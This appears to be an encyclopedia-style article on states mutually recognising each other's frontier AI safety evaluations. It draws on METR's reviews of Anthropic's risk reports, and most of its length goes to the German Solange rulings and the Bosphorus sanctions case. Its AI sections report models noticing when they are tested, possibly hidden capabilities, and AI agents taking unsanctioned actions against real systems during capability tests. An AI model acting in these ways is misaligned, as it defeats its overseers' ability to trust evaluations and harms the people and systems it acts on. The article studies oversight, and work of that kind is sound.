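# Conditional mutual recognition of AI safety evaluations between rival states

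## What recognising another state's AI evaluation would mean

Conditional mutual recognition of AI safety evaluations is a proposed arrangement in which each state would accept the other's tests of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at the time, as long as those tests protect people as well as its own do. Each state could still run its own checks or stop accepting the other's tests. States and their courts already rely on one another in roughly this way for arrest warrants, personal data and software security, sometimes with little trust between them.

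Recognising another state's AI evaluation means giving its authority's finding legal or practical effect without repeating the work. The recognising state relies on the finding, and the recognised state is the one whose authority made it. The case for doing this with AI is that most governments have to judge models that foreign companies built and someone else tested. The United States and China build most of the leading models, but every country faces the risks, as Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. Recognition is hardest between rival states, which compete over AI or security and have reason to doubt each other's reports.

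### What an evaluation produces

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold, with a reported result. The simplest result is a capability score. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, describes a benchmark called MirrorCode, in which an AI agent has to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the source code. Current agents can complete MirrorCode tasks that would take a person weeks. A score like this depends heavily on which tools the agent had, how long it could work, and how hard the testers tried to draw out its best performance (called elicitation), so two competent laboratories can get different scores from the same model. Britain's AI Security Institute reports in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) that an international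 network of such institutes has finished its first guidance on making evaluations comparable, including the settings under which a model generates answers and the criteria for scoring them.

A safeguard test measures whether the protections around a model hold when somebody attacks them. Those protections include training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests and filters that catch what the training misses. Capability and safeguard results may describe different versions of a model. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) records that the US testing body signed agreements in May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let the developers hand over models with reduced or removed safeguards. A capability score from such a test describes a version that ordinary customers will not use. A foreign government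 that receives the score without the safeguard results does not learn how well the protections on the customer version work.

The third product is a judgment about risk, which is more an argument than a measurement. The *Risk Report* published in August 2026 by Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, is an example. Its section on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, rests on eight claims. Among them are that the models probably have no strong hidden capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably stop catastrophic harm from some of the milder forms. The claim about unnoticed misalignment has four supports: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of the actual training, and an alignment assessment. Anthropic rates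 such misalignment "unlikely" on two of these grounds and "somewhat unlikely" on the other two, and combines them to reach "very unlikely". This works if the four supports are reasonably independent, but much less well if one hidden fault could undermine several of them. A foreign regulator who read only the final phrase could not tell which was the case.

### What a passed test leaves open

A failed test shows that a model can do something dangerous, but a passed test shows only that these testers, with these methods and this much time, did not get the model to do it. The model may have hidden an ability, the testers may have elicited it poorly, or the model may have noticed the test and behaved accordingly, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Anthropic lists evaluation awareness among the limitations of its own report, along with the chance that capabilities or tendencies change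 suddenly as models grow. In March 2026, METR (2026) had already made evaluation awareness part of its main disagreement with Anthropic's sabotage report on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. It argued that the alignment assessment might be less sensitive than it looked, because the model might know when it was being assessed.

A model that passes an evaluation in one country may run in another with different tools, in a different language and for different users, so the pass may not cover its use there. Singapore's institute, in a contribution to the network's work that AISI summarises, discusses how to test whole AI systems in realistic conditions, not just models.

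A favourable verdict can leave much open. In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because of the limits of what the models could do rather than the safeguards or the alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

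So the answer was probably right, but the method was not good enough to rely on. This is awkward for a recognising state because the verdict rested mainly on the model being too weak to do great harm, which is the first reason that will stop holding and does not cover the model's successor. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, headed his discussion "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low". A diplomatic summary could easily report the low risk and omit the doubts about the method.

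The terms of access matter as much as the findings. Jurkovic and colleagues worked solely from Anthropic's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it redacted nothing. That same month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's. The first results, published on 5 November, were METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. The study gives METR's top-level conclusions freely. Deeper access gave METR better evidence, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information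 that could accelerate ...".

In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If a law imposes duties when a model crosses a threshold, a foreign state that accepts the finding of low risk still does not know whether those duties apply. Anthropic had also updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons since its previous risk report, so "below the threshold" may not mean the same thing in two successive reports.

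### Who does the testing

METR is a private body. Recognition between states would run through public ones, which differ widely in their powers.

The British government founded the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. It tests frontier models by arrangement with their developers, often before release, but cannot block a release.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. Its access to models also depends on agreements with companies. The agreements of May 2026, for example, cover testing before and after release.

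The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. It both regulates and tests. The Act provides for the Office to demand information and evaluate models itself, and for the Commission to fine developers.

Several Chinese bodies share the work of evaluating AI. The Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, requires security assessments of many public AI services, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, runs tests and benchmarks. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) is active internationally and co-led the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* calls on countries to coordinate evaluations to produce "comparable, interpretable and reviewable evidence". It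 includes a disclaimer that it does not speak for any country, so it is a sign of interest among experts rather than an offer from the Chinese government.

This unevenness limits what a foreign state can recognise. Schwab and colleagues mapped twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, and found that almost every evaluation body lacked the power to act on its own findings. Outside the EU, none of the twenty imposed a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models. If a testing body makes no decisions, a foreign state can accept only its data or its opinion.

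### The steps of reliance

Reliance comes in degrees, the lowest of which is sharing information. Under the agreement in AISI's *Deepening our partnership with the Australian AI Safety Institute*, the two institutes collaborate on best practices and share research findings. This kind of sharing leaves each side free to ignore what it receives.

The next step is joint testing. In April 2024 the British and US institutes signed what *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency ITU, calls the first formal partnership. They pledged to run joint red-team exercises, which are organised attempts to make a model misbehave, and to share evaluation datasets. AISI also listed staff exchanges and shared access to models. Joint testing requires little trust in the other side's reports, since each side can watch the test.

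Accepting test data requires more trust. The relying body runs no tests, takes the other's results as honest and draws its own conclusion from them. The best AI example involves private parties rather than states. Jurkovic and colleagues had only Anthropic's account to work from, and they reached the same overall verdict as Anthropic for different reasons.

A body that accepts a conclusion does so without seeing most of the material behind it. For example, outside readers of METR's November assessment of AI research at Anthropic have the conclusion, METR's reputation, and its description of what Anthropic removed. Conclusions can also change. METR (2026) published an original and an updated review of a section in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report because Anthropic was revising the text. A state that accepts conclusions needs to know which version it has accepted and to be told when a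 new one appears.

The top step is accepting the other regulator's decision, so that a release one authority has approved may go ahead in both countries. In AI, for example, the EU AI Office would treat a model as fit for the European market because a US regulator had cleared it. This example is hypothetical because CAISI issues no such clearances.

No formal recognition of frontier AI evaluations appears to be in force anywhere as of early December 2026. The published agreements between institutes provide for cooperation, shared research and joint tests, but none obliges a state to accept another's evaluation in place of its own. A confidential arrangement, or a clause in a wider trade or technology deal, could exist without having come to light. Even close partners have been slow to settle the preliminaries. MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations*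 (2026) reports that the network that includes Britain, the United States and the EU agreed on principles such as reproducibility and transparency in February, but left open what information evaluators should share, which must be settled before states can go beyond joint testing.

### Recognition and its neighbours

Harmonisation makes rules or methods alike, and the network's non-binding guidance is a mild form of it. Harmonisation may make recognition easier, but two states can accept each other's results while testing differently, provided both are satisfied with the resulting protection. They can also refuse each other's results even if they run identical tests.

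A unilateral equivalence finding is one state's judgment that another's system is good enough. The other state does not have to reciprocate. The European Commission makes such findings about foreign privacy law, called adequacy decisions, which allow personal data to flow freely from Europe to the approved country. Mutual recognition joins two such judgments, so each side has something to lose, and one side's withdrawal may provoke the other's for reasons that have little to do with testing.

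A state that simply defers makes no judgment of its own. A country without an institute does this when it admits a foreign model on the strength of the developer's own report, even if it calls the practice something else. Under conditional recognition, the recognising state sets a condition and keeps a reserve power, which is the right to check for itself or to withdraw. A state without its own testers will struggle to notice when the condition has failed, so this right is of little use to it and its recognition may amount to deference.

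### Why states might want it and rivals might refuse

The most obvious benefit is less duplicated testing. If five governments each insist on their own full test, the developer has to support five tests, and the release is either delayed until the slowest is finished or goes ahead without them. Repeated testing also carries some risk. Schwab and colleagues cite a July 2026 account in which AISI recorded nineteen events across ten evaluation runs in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability tests.

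Experts are also scarce. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries' readiness to govern frontier AI and found that most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical safety and evaluation. In another contribution that AISI summarises, France's institute assumes that evaluators are short of time, computing power, access and expertise, and advises them to ask first which decision their work will inform. Access may be the tightest constraint. A state that hosts no frontier developer has to govern models from companies it can neither license nor tax, and it has few ways to get a version with the safeguards off. By relying on a state that has such a version, it could learn more about the models while doing less testing itself.

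Rivals would gain from all of this too, but they have better reasons to refuse. One is that the other government may test its national champion leniently, or not report a capability that its own armed forces want. Anthropic holds that independent evaluators should own no equity in the company they evaluate. A state body that tests the firm on which its government's AI strategy depends would have trouble meeting the spirit of that rule. The recognising state can still use results it suspects of bias if it discounts for the bias or retests a sample.

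The evidence that would persuade a rival is very often what a developer most wants to keep from rivals, as the stated purpose of Anthropic's redactions shows. Governments have secrets too. Canada's institute argues for maximum transparency but still favours withholding sensitive datasets on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber dangers, along with insights into how to break safeguards. Allies can share such material under secrecy agreements, but a rival is likely to get only a summary. Rival states would then have to skip accepting test data and go straight to accepting conclusions, with less evidence than allies have and more reason for doubt.

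Recognition is harder because current evaluations can miss risks even when they are done in good faith. METR, for example, was not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk. When a foreign evaluation turns out to be wrong, the recognising state may be unable to tell whether the evaluator made an honest mistake or concealed the risk. That doubt might cause only some awkwardness between allies, but it could end an arrangement between rivals.

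### The five parts of an "as long as" clause

A conditional clause is meant to give states some of the benefit of recognition without requiring them to trust each other. The best-known model comes from the Solange rulings of Germany's constitutional court on European law (*solange* is German for "as long as"). Such clauses have five parts in every field.

1. **The condition.** This is what has to stay true of the other system. It usually contains an equivalence test, the standard by which the recognising state judges whether the other system protects as well as its own. For AI the condition could concern the testers (their expertise, independence and access to the model) or their record (how often they miss a danger that others later find). Independence and access are easier to check, but testers can have both and still miss things.

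2. **The presumption.** While the condition holds, the recognising state assumes equivalent protection and does not re-examine each result. This is where the saving in time and experts comes from. A clause that lets the recognising state reopen every evaluation saves nothing.

3. **The threshold for rebuttal.** Rebuttal is evidence strong enough to overturn the presumption, in one case or for the whole system. The clause has to fix how serious the failing must be and how firmly somebody must prove it. METR's October review shows why the wording matters. Under a rule about wrong results it would rebut nothing, since METR thought the verdict probably correct. Under a rule about inadequate methods it might be enough.

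4. **Who decides.** The recognising state may judge for itself, or the parties may leave the matter to a joint committee, a court or an outside expert body. A state that judges its own case keeps full control and can abuse it. A joint committee of rivals can deadlock, so the clause needs to provide for what happens to the model in the meantime.

5. **What follows a failure.** The recognising state might disregard one result, demand a retest, suspend recognition for one class of danger such as cyberattack, or end the arrangement. Timing is a particular difficulty with AI. A government can order a company to withdraw a hosted service, but once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, other people hold copies and withdrawing recognition will not bring them back.

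## The Solange rulings: Germany's constitutional court and European law

The "as long as" clause comes from a dispute over an export deposit of 17,026.47 German marks. By the late 1960s the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the EU, was making rules that applied directly in its member states, and its Court of Justice in Luxembourg had held that those rules took precedence over national law. The Community's treaties had no list of fundamental rights, whereas Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, opens with one. The Federal Constitutional Court in Karlsruhe can strike down German laws that breach those rights. Neither the treaties nor the Basic Law settled what should happen when a Community rule conflicted with a German constitutional right.

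### Solange I: review until Europe has a catalogue of rights

In August 1967 a Frankfurt grain trader obtained a licence to export 20,000 tonnes of maize meal by the end of the year. Community rules required a deposit, which the firm would forfeit if it exported less. The German finance ministry then reimposed a levy that made exporting more expensive (Lang 2025, *Solange I in the Mirror of Time*). The firm exported a little over half the amount, forfeited 17,026.47 marks and sued. The Frankfurt Administrative Court referred the case to the Court of Justice, which upheld the deposit scheme in 1970 and added that not even a national constitution could override Community law. The Frankfurt judges did not accept this answer and referred the question to Germany's Federal Constitutional Court in Karlsruhe.

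In the Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of 29 May 1974* (1974), now known as Solange I, the judges split five to three. The majority held that Germany could hand powers to the Community but could not let Community law alter the basic structure of the constitution, which includes its fundamental rights. The Community had no directly elected parliament with legislative powers and no written catalogue of rights as dependable as Germany's. The majority acknowledged that the Court of Justice's rulings had been favourable to rights, but thought case law alone could not give enough certainty. As long as the Community lacked a catalogue that a parliament had adopted and that matched the Basic Law's, German courts had to refer conflicts between Community law and German fundamental rights to the Constitutional Court.

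The majority limited this power in two ways. A German court had to ask the Court of Justice first, and the constitutional court would only forbid German authorities to apply a Community rule, never declare it invalid. All eight judges then agreed that the deposit scheme breached no German right, so the court had no need to use the large power it had claimed. Lang thinks rights were hardly at stake, since the Community subsidised this trade heavily and needed the deposits to get reliable figures on exports.

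Justices Rupp, Hirsch and Wand dissented. They agreed that Germany could transfer powers only to a body that respected core rights, but thought that the Community already did. The Court of Justice drew on the constitutional traditions of the member states, and two weeks earlier, in *Nold*, it had said that it could not uphold measures incompatible with the rights in those constitutions. The dissenters thought it made no difference whether a written catalogue or case law protected these rights. They warned that if every national court applied its own constitution, a Community rule might apply in some countries but not in others. They also thought that declaring a rule "inapplicable in Germany" amounted to declaring it void, which only the Court of Justice could do.

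Mayer (2025), in *A Parallel Legal Universe*, points out that the majority and the dissent both accepted that the constitution set limits, and disagreed only about whether a German court had jurisdiction to enforce them. The dissent offered no way to respond if European protection later got worse. The majority's condition was so formal that it could stay unmet for decades, however well the Court of Justice protected people.

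### Solange II: trust until somebody shows a general failure

In July 1976 a German company applied to import 1,000 tonnes of preserved mushrooms from Taiwan, and a federal agency refused under a Community measure protecting the European market. The Court of Justice upheld the measure, and the company complained to Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. In its *Order of 22 October 1986* (1986), known as Solange II, the court unanimously declined to examine the measure. Since Solange I it had reviewed Community law on the grounds that Europe did not yet protect fundamental rights adequately. It now decided that it would resume such reviews only if European protection of those rights failed.

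The judges described how the Court of Justice in Luxembourg had come to protect fundamental rights. In 1959 it had said that enforcing national constitutional rights was not its job. Ten years later, in *Stauder*, it recognised fundamental rights as part of the Community's own general principles of law. The judges considered *Nold* the most important step. Since then the Court of Justice had dealt with property, the freedom to trade, equality, religion and family life, and had firmly established the requirement of proportionality, under which a measure could not burden people more than its purpose justified. It had recognised the rights to be heard and to an effective remedy, and it drew on the European Convention on Human Rights, which every member state had by then joined. In 1977 the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission had jointly declared that they would respect fundamental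 rights.

This was still not the catalogue that the court had demanded in 1974. The judges decided that the joint declaration and the national parliaments' approval of the Convention were enough. They also said that the remark about an elected parliament had described the Community as it was in 1974 and was not a constitutional requirement. In effect the court relaxed its own condition, which allowed it to end the conflict. But an authority that is free to reinterpret its condition can also make it stricter.

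Under the new standard, the Constitutional Court will not review Community legislation against German rights as long as the Communities, and above all the Court of Justice, "generally guarantee" effective protection that is "essentially equivalent" (in other translations, "substantially similar") to what the Basic Law makes inalienable. The protection need not match German practice in every detail. The German judges accepted that it might have gaps, because the Court of Justice developed rights case by case and some questions had never reached it. They looked at that court's general attitude to rights. The European Court of Human Rights later adopted a similar presumption in *Bosphorus*, a sanctions case.

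The German judges asked whether the Court of Justice was independent, followed a fair procedure and could provide a remedy, and they reviewed its decisions. The equivalent in an AI clause would be to examine both the testers and their record.

Because the test was whether the European Community generally protected fundamental rights, the German judges said they could not decide whether the measure had violated the mushroom importer's rights. The company also complained that the Court of Justice had denied it a proper hearing. The judges answered that even if this were true, one such failure would not show that the Court of Justice generally refused people a hearing.

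### Did the threat of review cause the change?

The Court of Justice issued its rights rulings in *Stauder* and *Nold* almost five years and fifteen days before Solange I, respectively. Most scholars who have written on the question nonetheless credit Solange I with making the Court of Justice take rights seriously. Ulrich Everling, a former judge of that court, therefore called the story a legend, and the scholars Delledonne and Fabbrini call it a founding myth. Mayer adds that when the judges in Karlsruhe wrote Solange I, which found European protection of rights inadequate, they already had an advance copy of *Nold*. Their court praised that ruling highly in 1986.

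Lang replies that a threat can work before anybody carries it out. The Frankfurt court had sent the maize case to Karlsruhe in 1971. While it was pending, Pierre Pescatore, an influential judge in Luxembourg, tried at his president's request to win over Walter Seuffert, who presided over the German panel. Pescatore recalled in 2003 that he had failed. Lang thinks the Court of Justice wrote *Nold* partly to appease Karlsruhe and may have timed it to come before the German ruling. The conversation shows that judges in Luxembourg were worried, but no record of its substance survives, and the idea that the timing was deliberate is a guess.

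The evidence from after 1974 is better. Lang finds little real analysis of rights in the early rulings and much more in *Hauer* (1979), which a German court had referred to the Court of Justice while announcing that it would go to the constitutional court afterwards. The constitutional court's threat is linked more directly to the 1977 declaration. Drawing on archival work by Bill Davies, Lang traces the idea for the declaration to a conversation between Chancellor Helmut Schmidt and Gerhard Reischl, a German advocate general at the Court of Justice, about how to satisfy the constitutional court. The declaration, which the threat had helped to produce, was then part of the evidence that persuaded the constitutional court to lift the threat in Solange II.

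Mayer doubts that European rights would have developed very differently without Solange I. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights of 2000 grew out of a promise by the German government that took office in 1998, and Mayer sees no connection with the exchanges between the courts. Mayer and Lang agree that the Court of Justice very rarely strikes down EU legislation for violating rights, and both cite its 2014 ruling on data retention as an exception. The German court's threat probably improved the declarations and the reasoning more than the results. Similarly, a testing institute that feared losing recognition might improve its reports before its tests.

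The German constitutional court's influence also depended on the Court of Justice needing German courts to keep applying Community law. A state has no such leverage if its rival does not much want its recognition.

### The banana market order: why nobody could meet the test

Solange II did not settle what a challenger had to show, and the constitutional court answered that question in a case about bananas. Germany had imported 1.371 million tonnes duty-free in 1992, but a Community regulation of 1993 replaced this with a Europe-wide quota and heavy levies on anything above it. The regulation also reserved 30 per cent of the quota for traders who had dealt in bananas from the Community or from favoured African, Caribbean and Pacific countries. Nineteen companies in the Atlanta group sued. They had been importing about 410,000 tonnes a year from other countries. The Court of Justice upheld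 the regulation, and the Frankfurt Administrative Court, which had also referred the maize case, referred this one to the constitutional court.

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the Second Senate of 7 June 2000* (2000) ended the case without a ruling on the importers' rights. The judges held unanimously that a challenge of this kind is inadmissible unless it shows in detail that European protection has generally fallen below the standard of Solange II. That requires comparing German and European protection, as the court had done in 1986. The Frankfurt court had argued only that this one regulation violated the importers' rights. It had also failed to deal properly with a 1996 judgment in which the Court of Justice obliged the Commission to take any transitional measures it judged necessary, a sign that the European safeguards were working.

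No challenger has met this test, mainly because of how the procedure works. To prove a general decline, an importer would have to analyse years of another court's decisions as well as its own case. It must do so at the outset, since the judges will not investigate an inadmissible claim. If ten importers each suffer a serious injustice, each may fail separately because nobody is responsible for considering their cases together. Even a visible decline may not be enough if the core of the right survives.

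The rule made the arrangement stable. Traders and officials could rely on Community law without waiting for a ruling from Karlsruhe, and the two courts stopped duplicating each other's work. That stability may justify leaving some errors uncorrected when the harm is lost banana sales. In an AI clause, the same rule would keep recognition in force after the other side's testers had missed a dangerous capability, and the recognising state could withdraw it only after a pattern of misses.

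### How review came back

By 2000 the court had already claimed a second ground for reviewing European law, besides the fundamental rights covered by Solange II. In its Maastricht judgment of 1993 it had said it could check whether European institutions were acting *ultra vires*, beyond the powers that the member states had given them. In its Lisbon judgment of 2009 it added a power to protect the constitution's identity.

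The court set out the ultra vires test in a case brought by Honeywell. In *Mangold* (2005), the Court of Justice had ruled that a German law on fixed-term contracts for older workers discriminated by age. Germany's Federal Labour Court followed *Mangold* in a dispute over a Honeywell worker's contract, and the company argued that the Court of Justice had exceeded its powers. The Federal Constitutional Court rejected the complaint in its *Order of 6 July 2010* (2010). It would find an act ultra vires only if the act manifestly exceeded the EU's powers and caused a structurally significant shift of power away from the member states, and only after the Court of Justice had had an opportunity to rule on it. Judge Herbert Landau dissented because he thought *Mangold* obviously exceeded those powers. The legal scholar Pechstein, in *Zur Honeywell-Entscheidung des BVerfG vom 6.7.2010*, noted that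 the decision eased relations with the Court of Justice but raised the worry that the reserve power was now only rhetorical.

Through identity review, the constitutional court returned to examining individual cases. In 1992 a court in Florence sentenced a US citizen, Mr R, in his absence to 30 years in prison for cocaine smuggling and mafia membership. He said he had not known about the trial. A court in Düsseldorf approved his surrender to Italy under a European arrest warrant, which commits EU states to hand over wanted people with few checks. The constitutional court overturned that decision for violating human dignity (Völkerrechtsblog, *A new Solange judgment from Germany*, 2016).

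The German parliament cannot amend the Basic Law's protection of human dignity, so it cannot give the EU power to override it. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the Second Senate of 15 December 2015* (2015) placed the principle of individual guilt within this protected core, and the court promised to uphold it "in every individual case". A challenger who invokes the core therefore need not prove a general decline in EU rights protection, although the judges set strict requirements for such complaints. Sarmiento (2016) observed in *Awakenings* that the court had never before applied identity review to a case that EU law fully covered. The judges avoided a direct clash by finding that EU law, properly read, did not require the surrender sought under the European arrest warrant either. A few months later, the EU's Court of Justice set its own limits on such warrants.

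The combination is a sensible design. The presumption covers most rights, and there the court tolerates individual errors to keep the system working. A small set of interests stays outside the presumption. That set is hard to keep small, because the court decides what belongs in it and benefits from enlarging it.

### The bond-buying judgment

On 5 May 2020 the court used its ultra vires power against the EU for the first time. The case concerned the European Central Bank's purchases of government bonds, which by then came to about two trillion euros. The complainants argued that the bank had gone beyond monetary policy, its proper task, into economic policy, which belongs mainly to the member states. As Honeywell required, the German court had first asked the Court of Justice, which upheld the programme in December 2018. The German judges ruled, by seven votes to one, that this judgment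 was itself ultra vires and did not bind them. In their view the Court of Justice had not seriously examined whether the purchases were proportionate, because it had ignored their effects on savers, house prices and public debt. The German central bank would have to stop taking part unless the European Central Bank showed within three months that it had weighed such effects.

The judgment is hard to reconcile with the court's earlier positions. It is odd to call a breach manifest when the full Grand Chamber of the Court of Justice had found none. Mayer, who calls the judgment a fiasco, notes that even the majority in Solange I had said that the German court could not rule on whether Community legislation complied with the Community's own treaties.

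The practical consequences were small. The European Central Bank supplied documents on its reasoning, the German parliament declared itself satisfied in July 2020, and the purchases continued. In 2021 the constitutional court rejected applications to enforce the judgment further. The court had found fault with the bank's reasoning, and the only change it obtained was better reasoning. For AI evaluations, the nearest equivalent would be rejecting a report because its method was inadequate and accepting the same verdict once the testers had filled the gaps.

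The Commission nevertheless opened an infringement case against Germany in June 2021, arguing that the judgment had breached the primacy of EU law. It closed the case that December without going to court, after the German government affirmed the primacy of EU law and recognised that the Court of Justice's decisions are final and binding and that only that court can review the legality of EU acts. The government also promised to use all the means at its disposal to prevent another ultra vires finding, but this promise was weak because a government cannot instruct an independent court. After Solange I, the Commission had settled for even less. Mayer found in government files that it dropped a planned infringement case in November 1975 and wrote that it expected the danger never to materialise.

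The constitutional court kept its power to review EU acts. In December 2022 it dismissed a challenge to the EU's borrowing for its pandemic recovery fund, but it still tested whether the borrowing was ultra vires, meaning beyond the EU's legal powers. One judge, Peter Müller, dissented and wanted stricter scrutiny.

### The Polish case and the last word

A case against Poland, unlike either infringement episode, produced a ruling on who has final authority. In July and October 2021, the Polish Constitutional Court resisted the Court of Justice's rulings on the independence of Polish judges by declaring parts of the EU treaties, as the Court of Justice interpreted them, incompatible with the Polish constitution. The Commission sued, and on 18 December 2025 the Court of Justice upheld the action in full in case C-448/23, *Commission v Poland*.

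According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, *The Polish Constitutional Court infringed several fundamental principles of EU law* (2025), national courts cannot determine the limits of the EU's powers on their own. A national court that doubts whether an EU act is within those powers, or whether the Court of Justice has read the law correctly, may refer the question to the Court of Justice, whose answer is final. A state also cannot invoke its constitutional identity to escape common values, such as the rule of law, that it accepted when it joined. Wahl (2026), in *ECJ Reprimands Polish Constitutional Court and Denies its Independence*, reads the judgment as ruling out both ultra vires review and identity review as ways around the primacy of EU law.

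The judgment is against Poland, but its reasoning leaves no room for the German reserve power either. According to the Court of Justice, the German constitutional court may express doubts but must then accept the answer, which it refused to do in 2020. The arrangement has lasted for decades, even though the Court of Justice does not accept that the German court may withdraw recognition, because the German court seldom does so and a court with doubts has to consult the Court of Justice before it acts. Rival states would have no shared court, so their clause would have to specify who hears the objection.

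The two national courts also differed in their independence. The German court is independent, whatever one thinks of its bond-buying judgment. The Court of Justice found that the Polish court lacked independence because Poland had broken fundamental rules in appointing three of its judges in December 2015 and its president a year later. A former prime minister from the party in power at the time of those appointments called the ruling a "usurpation", according to Notes from Poland's *Polish constitutional tribunal violated European law, rules EU court* (2025). Under an "as long as" clause, the recognising side usually checks the other's independence, but in the Polish case the court claiming the right to check was itself of doubtful independence.

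## Sanctions cases: Bosphorus and Kadi

In Solange II, German judges decided how far to trust European law under the German constitution. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg later faced the same question for every EU member state. The court is separate from the EU and hears complaints that a state, whether or not it belongs to the EU, has breached the European Convention on Human Rights. The EU has not joined the Convention, so nobody can bring a complaint against it in Strasbourg. A person harmed by an EU rule can only complain about the state that applied it, and that state will answer that EU law left it no choice. Sanctions add a further layer, because the EU is often carrying out an order from the UN Security Council.

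### The aircraft in Dublin

In April 1992 Bosphorus, a new Turkish charter company, leased two Boeing 737s from Yugoslav Airlines for four years. It paid a million dollars up front for each aircraft and $150,000 a month. Bosphorus supplied the crews and decided where the planes flew, and it operated no other aircraft. The UN Security Council was imposing sanctions on Serbia and Montenegro over the wars in the former Yugoslavia. In April 1993 it told states to impound any aircraft in which someone from those republics held a majority or controlling interest, and within two weeks the European Community repeated the order in a regulation.

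One of the aircraft landed in Dublin that May for maintenance. The company paid the $250,000 bill on 28 May, and the Irish authorities stopped the aircraft while it was waiting for clearance to take off (European Court of Human Rights, *Bosphorus Hava Yolları Turizm ve Ticaret Anonim Şirketi v. Ireland*, 2005). All sides accepted that the lease was genuine. The Irish High Court ruled for the company twice. The Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice in Luxembourg to interpret the regulation, and in July 1996 it ruled that the regulation covered the aircraft. It added that the aim of ending a war justified even substantial losses to innocent businesses.

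By then both leases had expired. The Security Council had eased the sanctions in 1994, but not for aircraft that states had already impounded. When Ireland released the aircraft in July 1997, Bosphorus Airways had lost its business, though it had done nothing wrong. The aircraft went back to Yugoslav Airlines, the target of the sanctions, which had put up about 390,000 Irish pounds for costs.

### From "no discretion" to "manifestly deficient"

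Bosphorus complained that Ireland had violated its right to property. Seventeen Strasbourg judges unanimously rejected the complaint on 30 June 2005.

The judges first asked whether Ireland had had any choice. The regulation applied directly, without any Irish law to implement it. Ireland's duty of loyal cooperation with the Community required the minister to appeal against the High Court's ruling. The Supreme Court, as the court of last resort, had to refer the question to Luxembourg and follow the answer. Ireland had therefore exercised no discretion. If it had, the judges would have held it fully responsible, without any presumption in its favour.

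The judges then had to reconcile two principles. The Convention allows states to transfer powers to an international organisation, but a state could avoid its Convention obligations if transferring a power also removed its responsibility. The judges' compromise was that a state may act on its obligations to the organisation as long as the organisation's protection of fundamental rights is at least equivalent to the Convention's, both in the rights it recognises and in how it enforces them. They used "equivalent" to mean "comparable", because requiring identical protection could obstruct international cooperation. They also said that no finding of equivalence could be final, because the organisation's protection might change.

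Where protection is equivalent, the court presumes that a state has respected the Convention if it did no more than carry out its obligations. The presumption falls if the protection of Convention rights in a particular case was "manifestly deficient".

The judges found the Community's protection of rights equivalent to the Convention's. Community courts treated respect for rights as a condition of lawful legislation and drew heavily on the Convention. Individuals had only limited access to the Court of Justice, but they could sue in national courts, which could refer questions to it. In one short paragraph, the judges also found that protection had not been manifestly deficient in this company's case. They cited the purpose of the sanctions and the Court of Justice's ruling, and saw no dysfunction in the system for protecting rights.

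Germany's Constitutional Court requires proof of a general decline in protection to rebut the presumption of equivalence, but at the European Court of Human Rights a manifest failure in one case can be enough. The general finding of equivalence still stands afterwards. On the same principle, a state could reject one badly flawed AI safety evaluation without declaring the institute that produced it unreliable.

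### What the concurring judges feared

Six of the seventeen judges agreed that the company should lose but objected to the presumption. They would have asked only whether impounding the aircraft struck a fair balance between the public interest and the company's. They thought the majority had praised the Community system in the abstract and passed over its gaps. The national court decides whether to refer a question to Luxembourg, and the person harmed has no right to insist. A reference also differs from an appeal because it comes before the national court decides, whereas Strasbourg reviews the finished case from outside. The six warned that unless Strasbourg checked equivalence case by case, a Community standard might replace the Convention's, and nobody would have the authority to check whether the two still matched.

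They also objected to the "manifest deficiency" threshold. The Convention already sets a minimum, so a court that intervenes only against manifest deficiencies tolerates some protection below that minimum. States outside the EU would still face full review, which would create a double standard.

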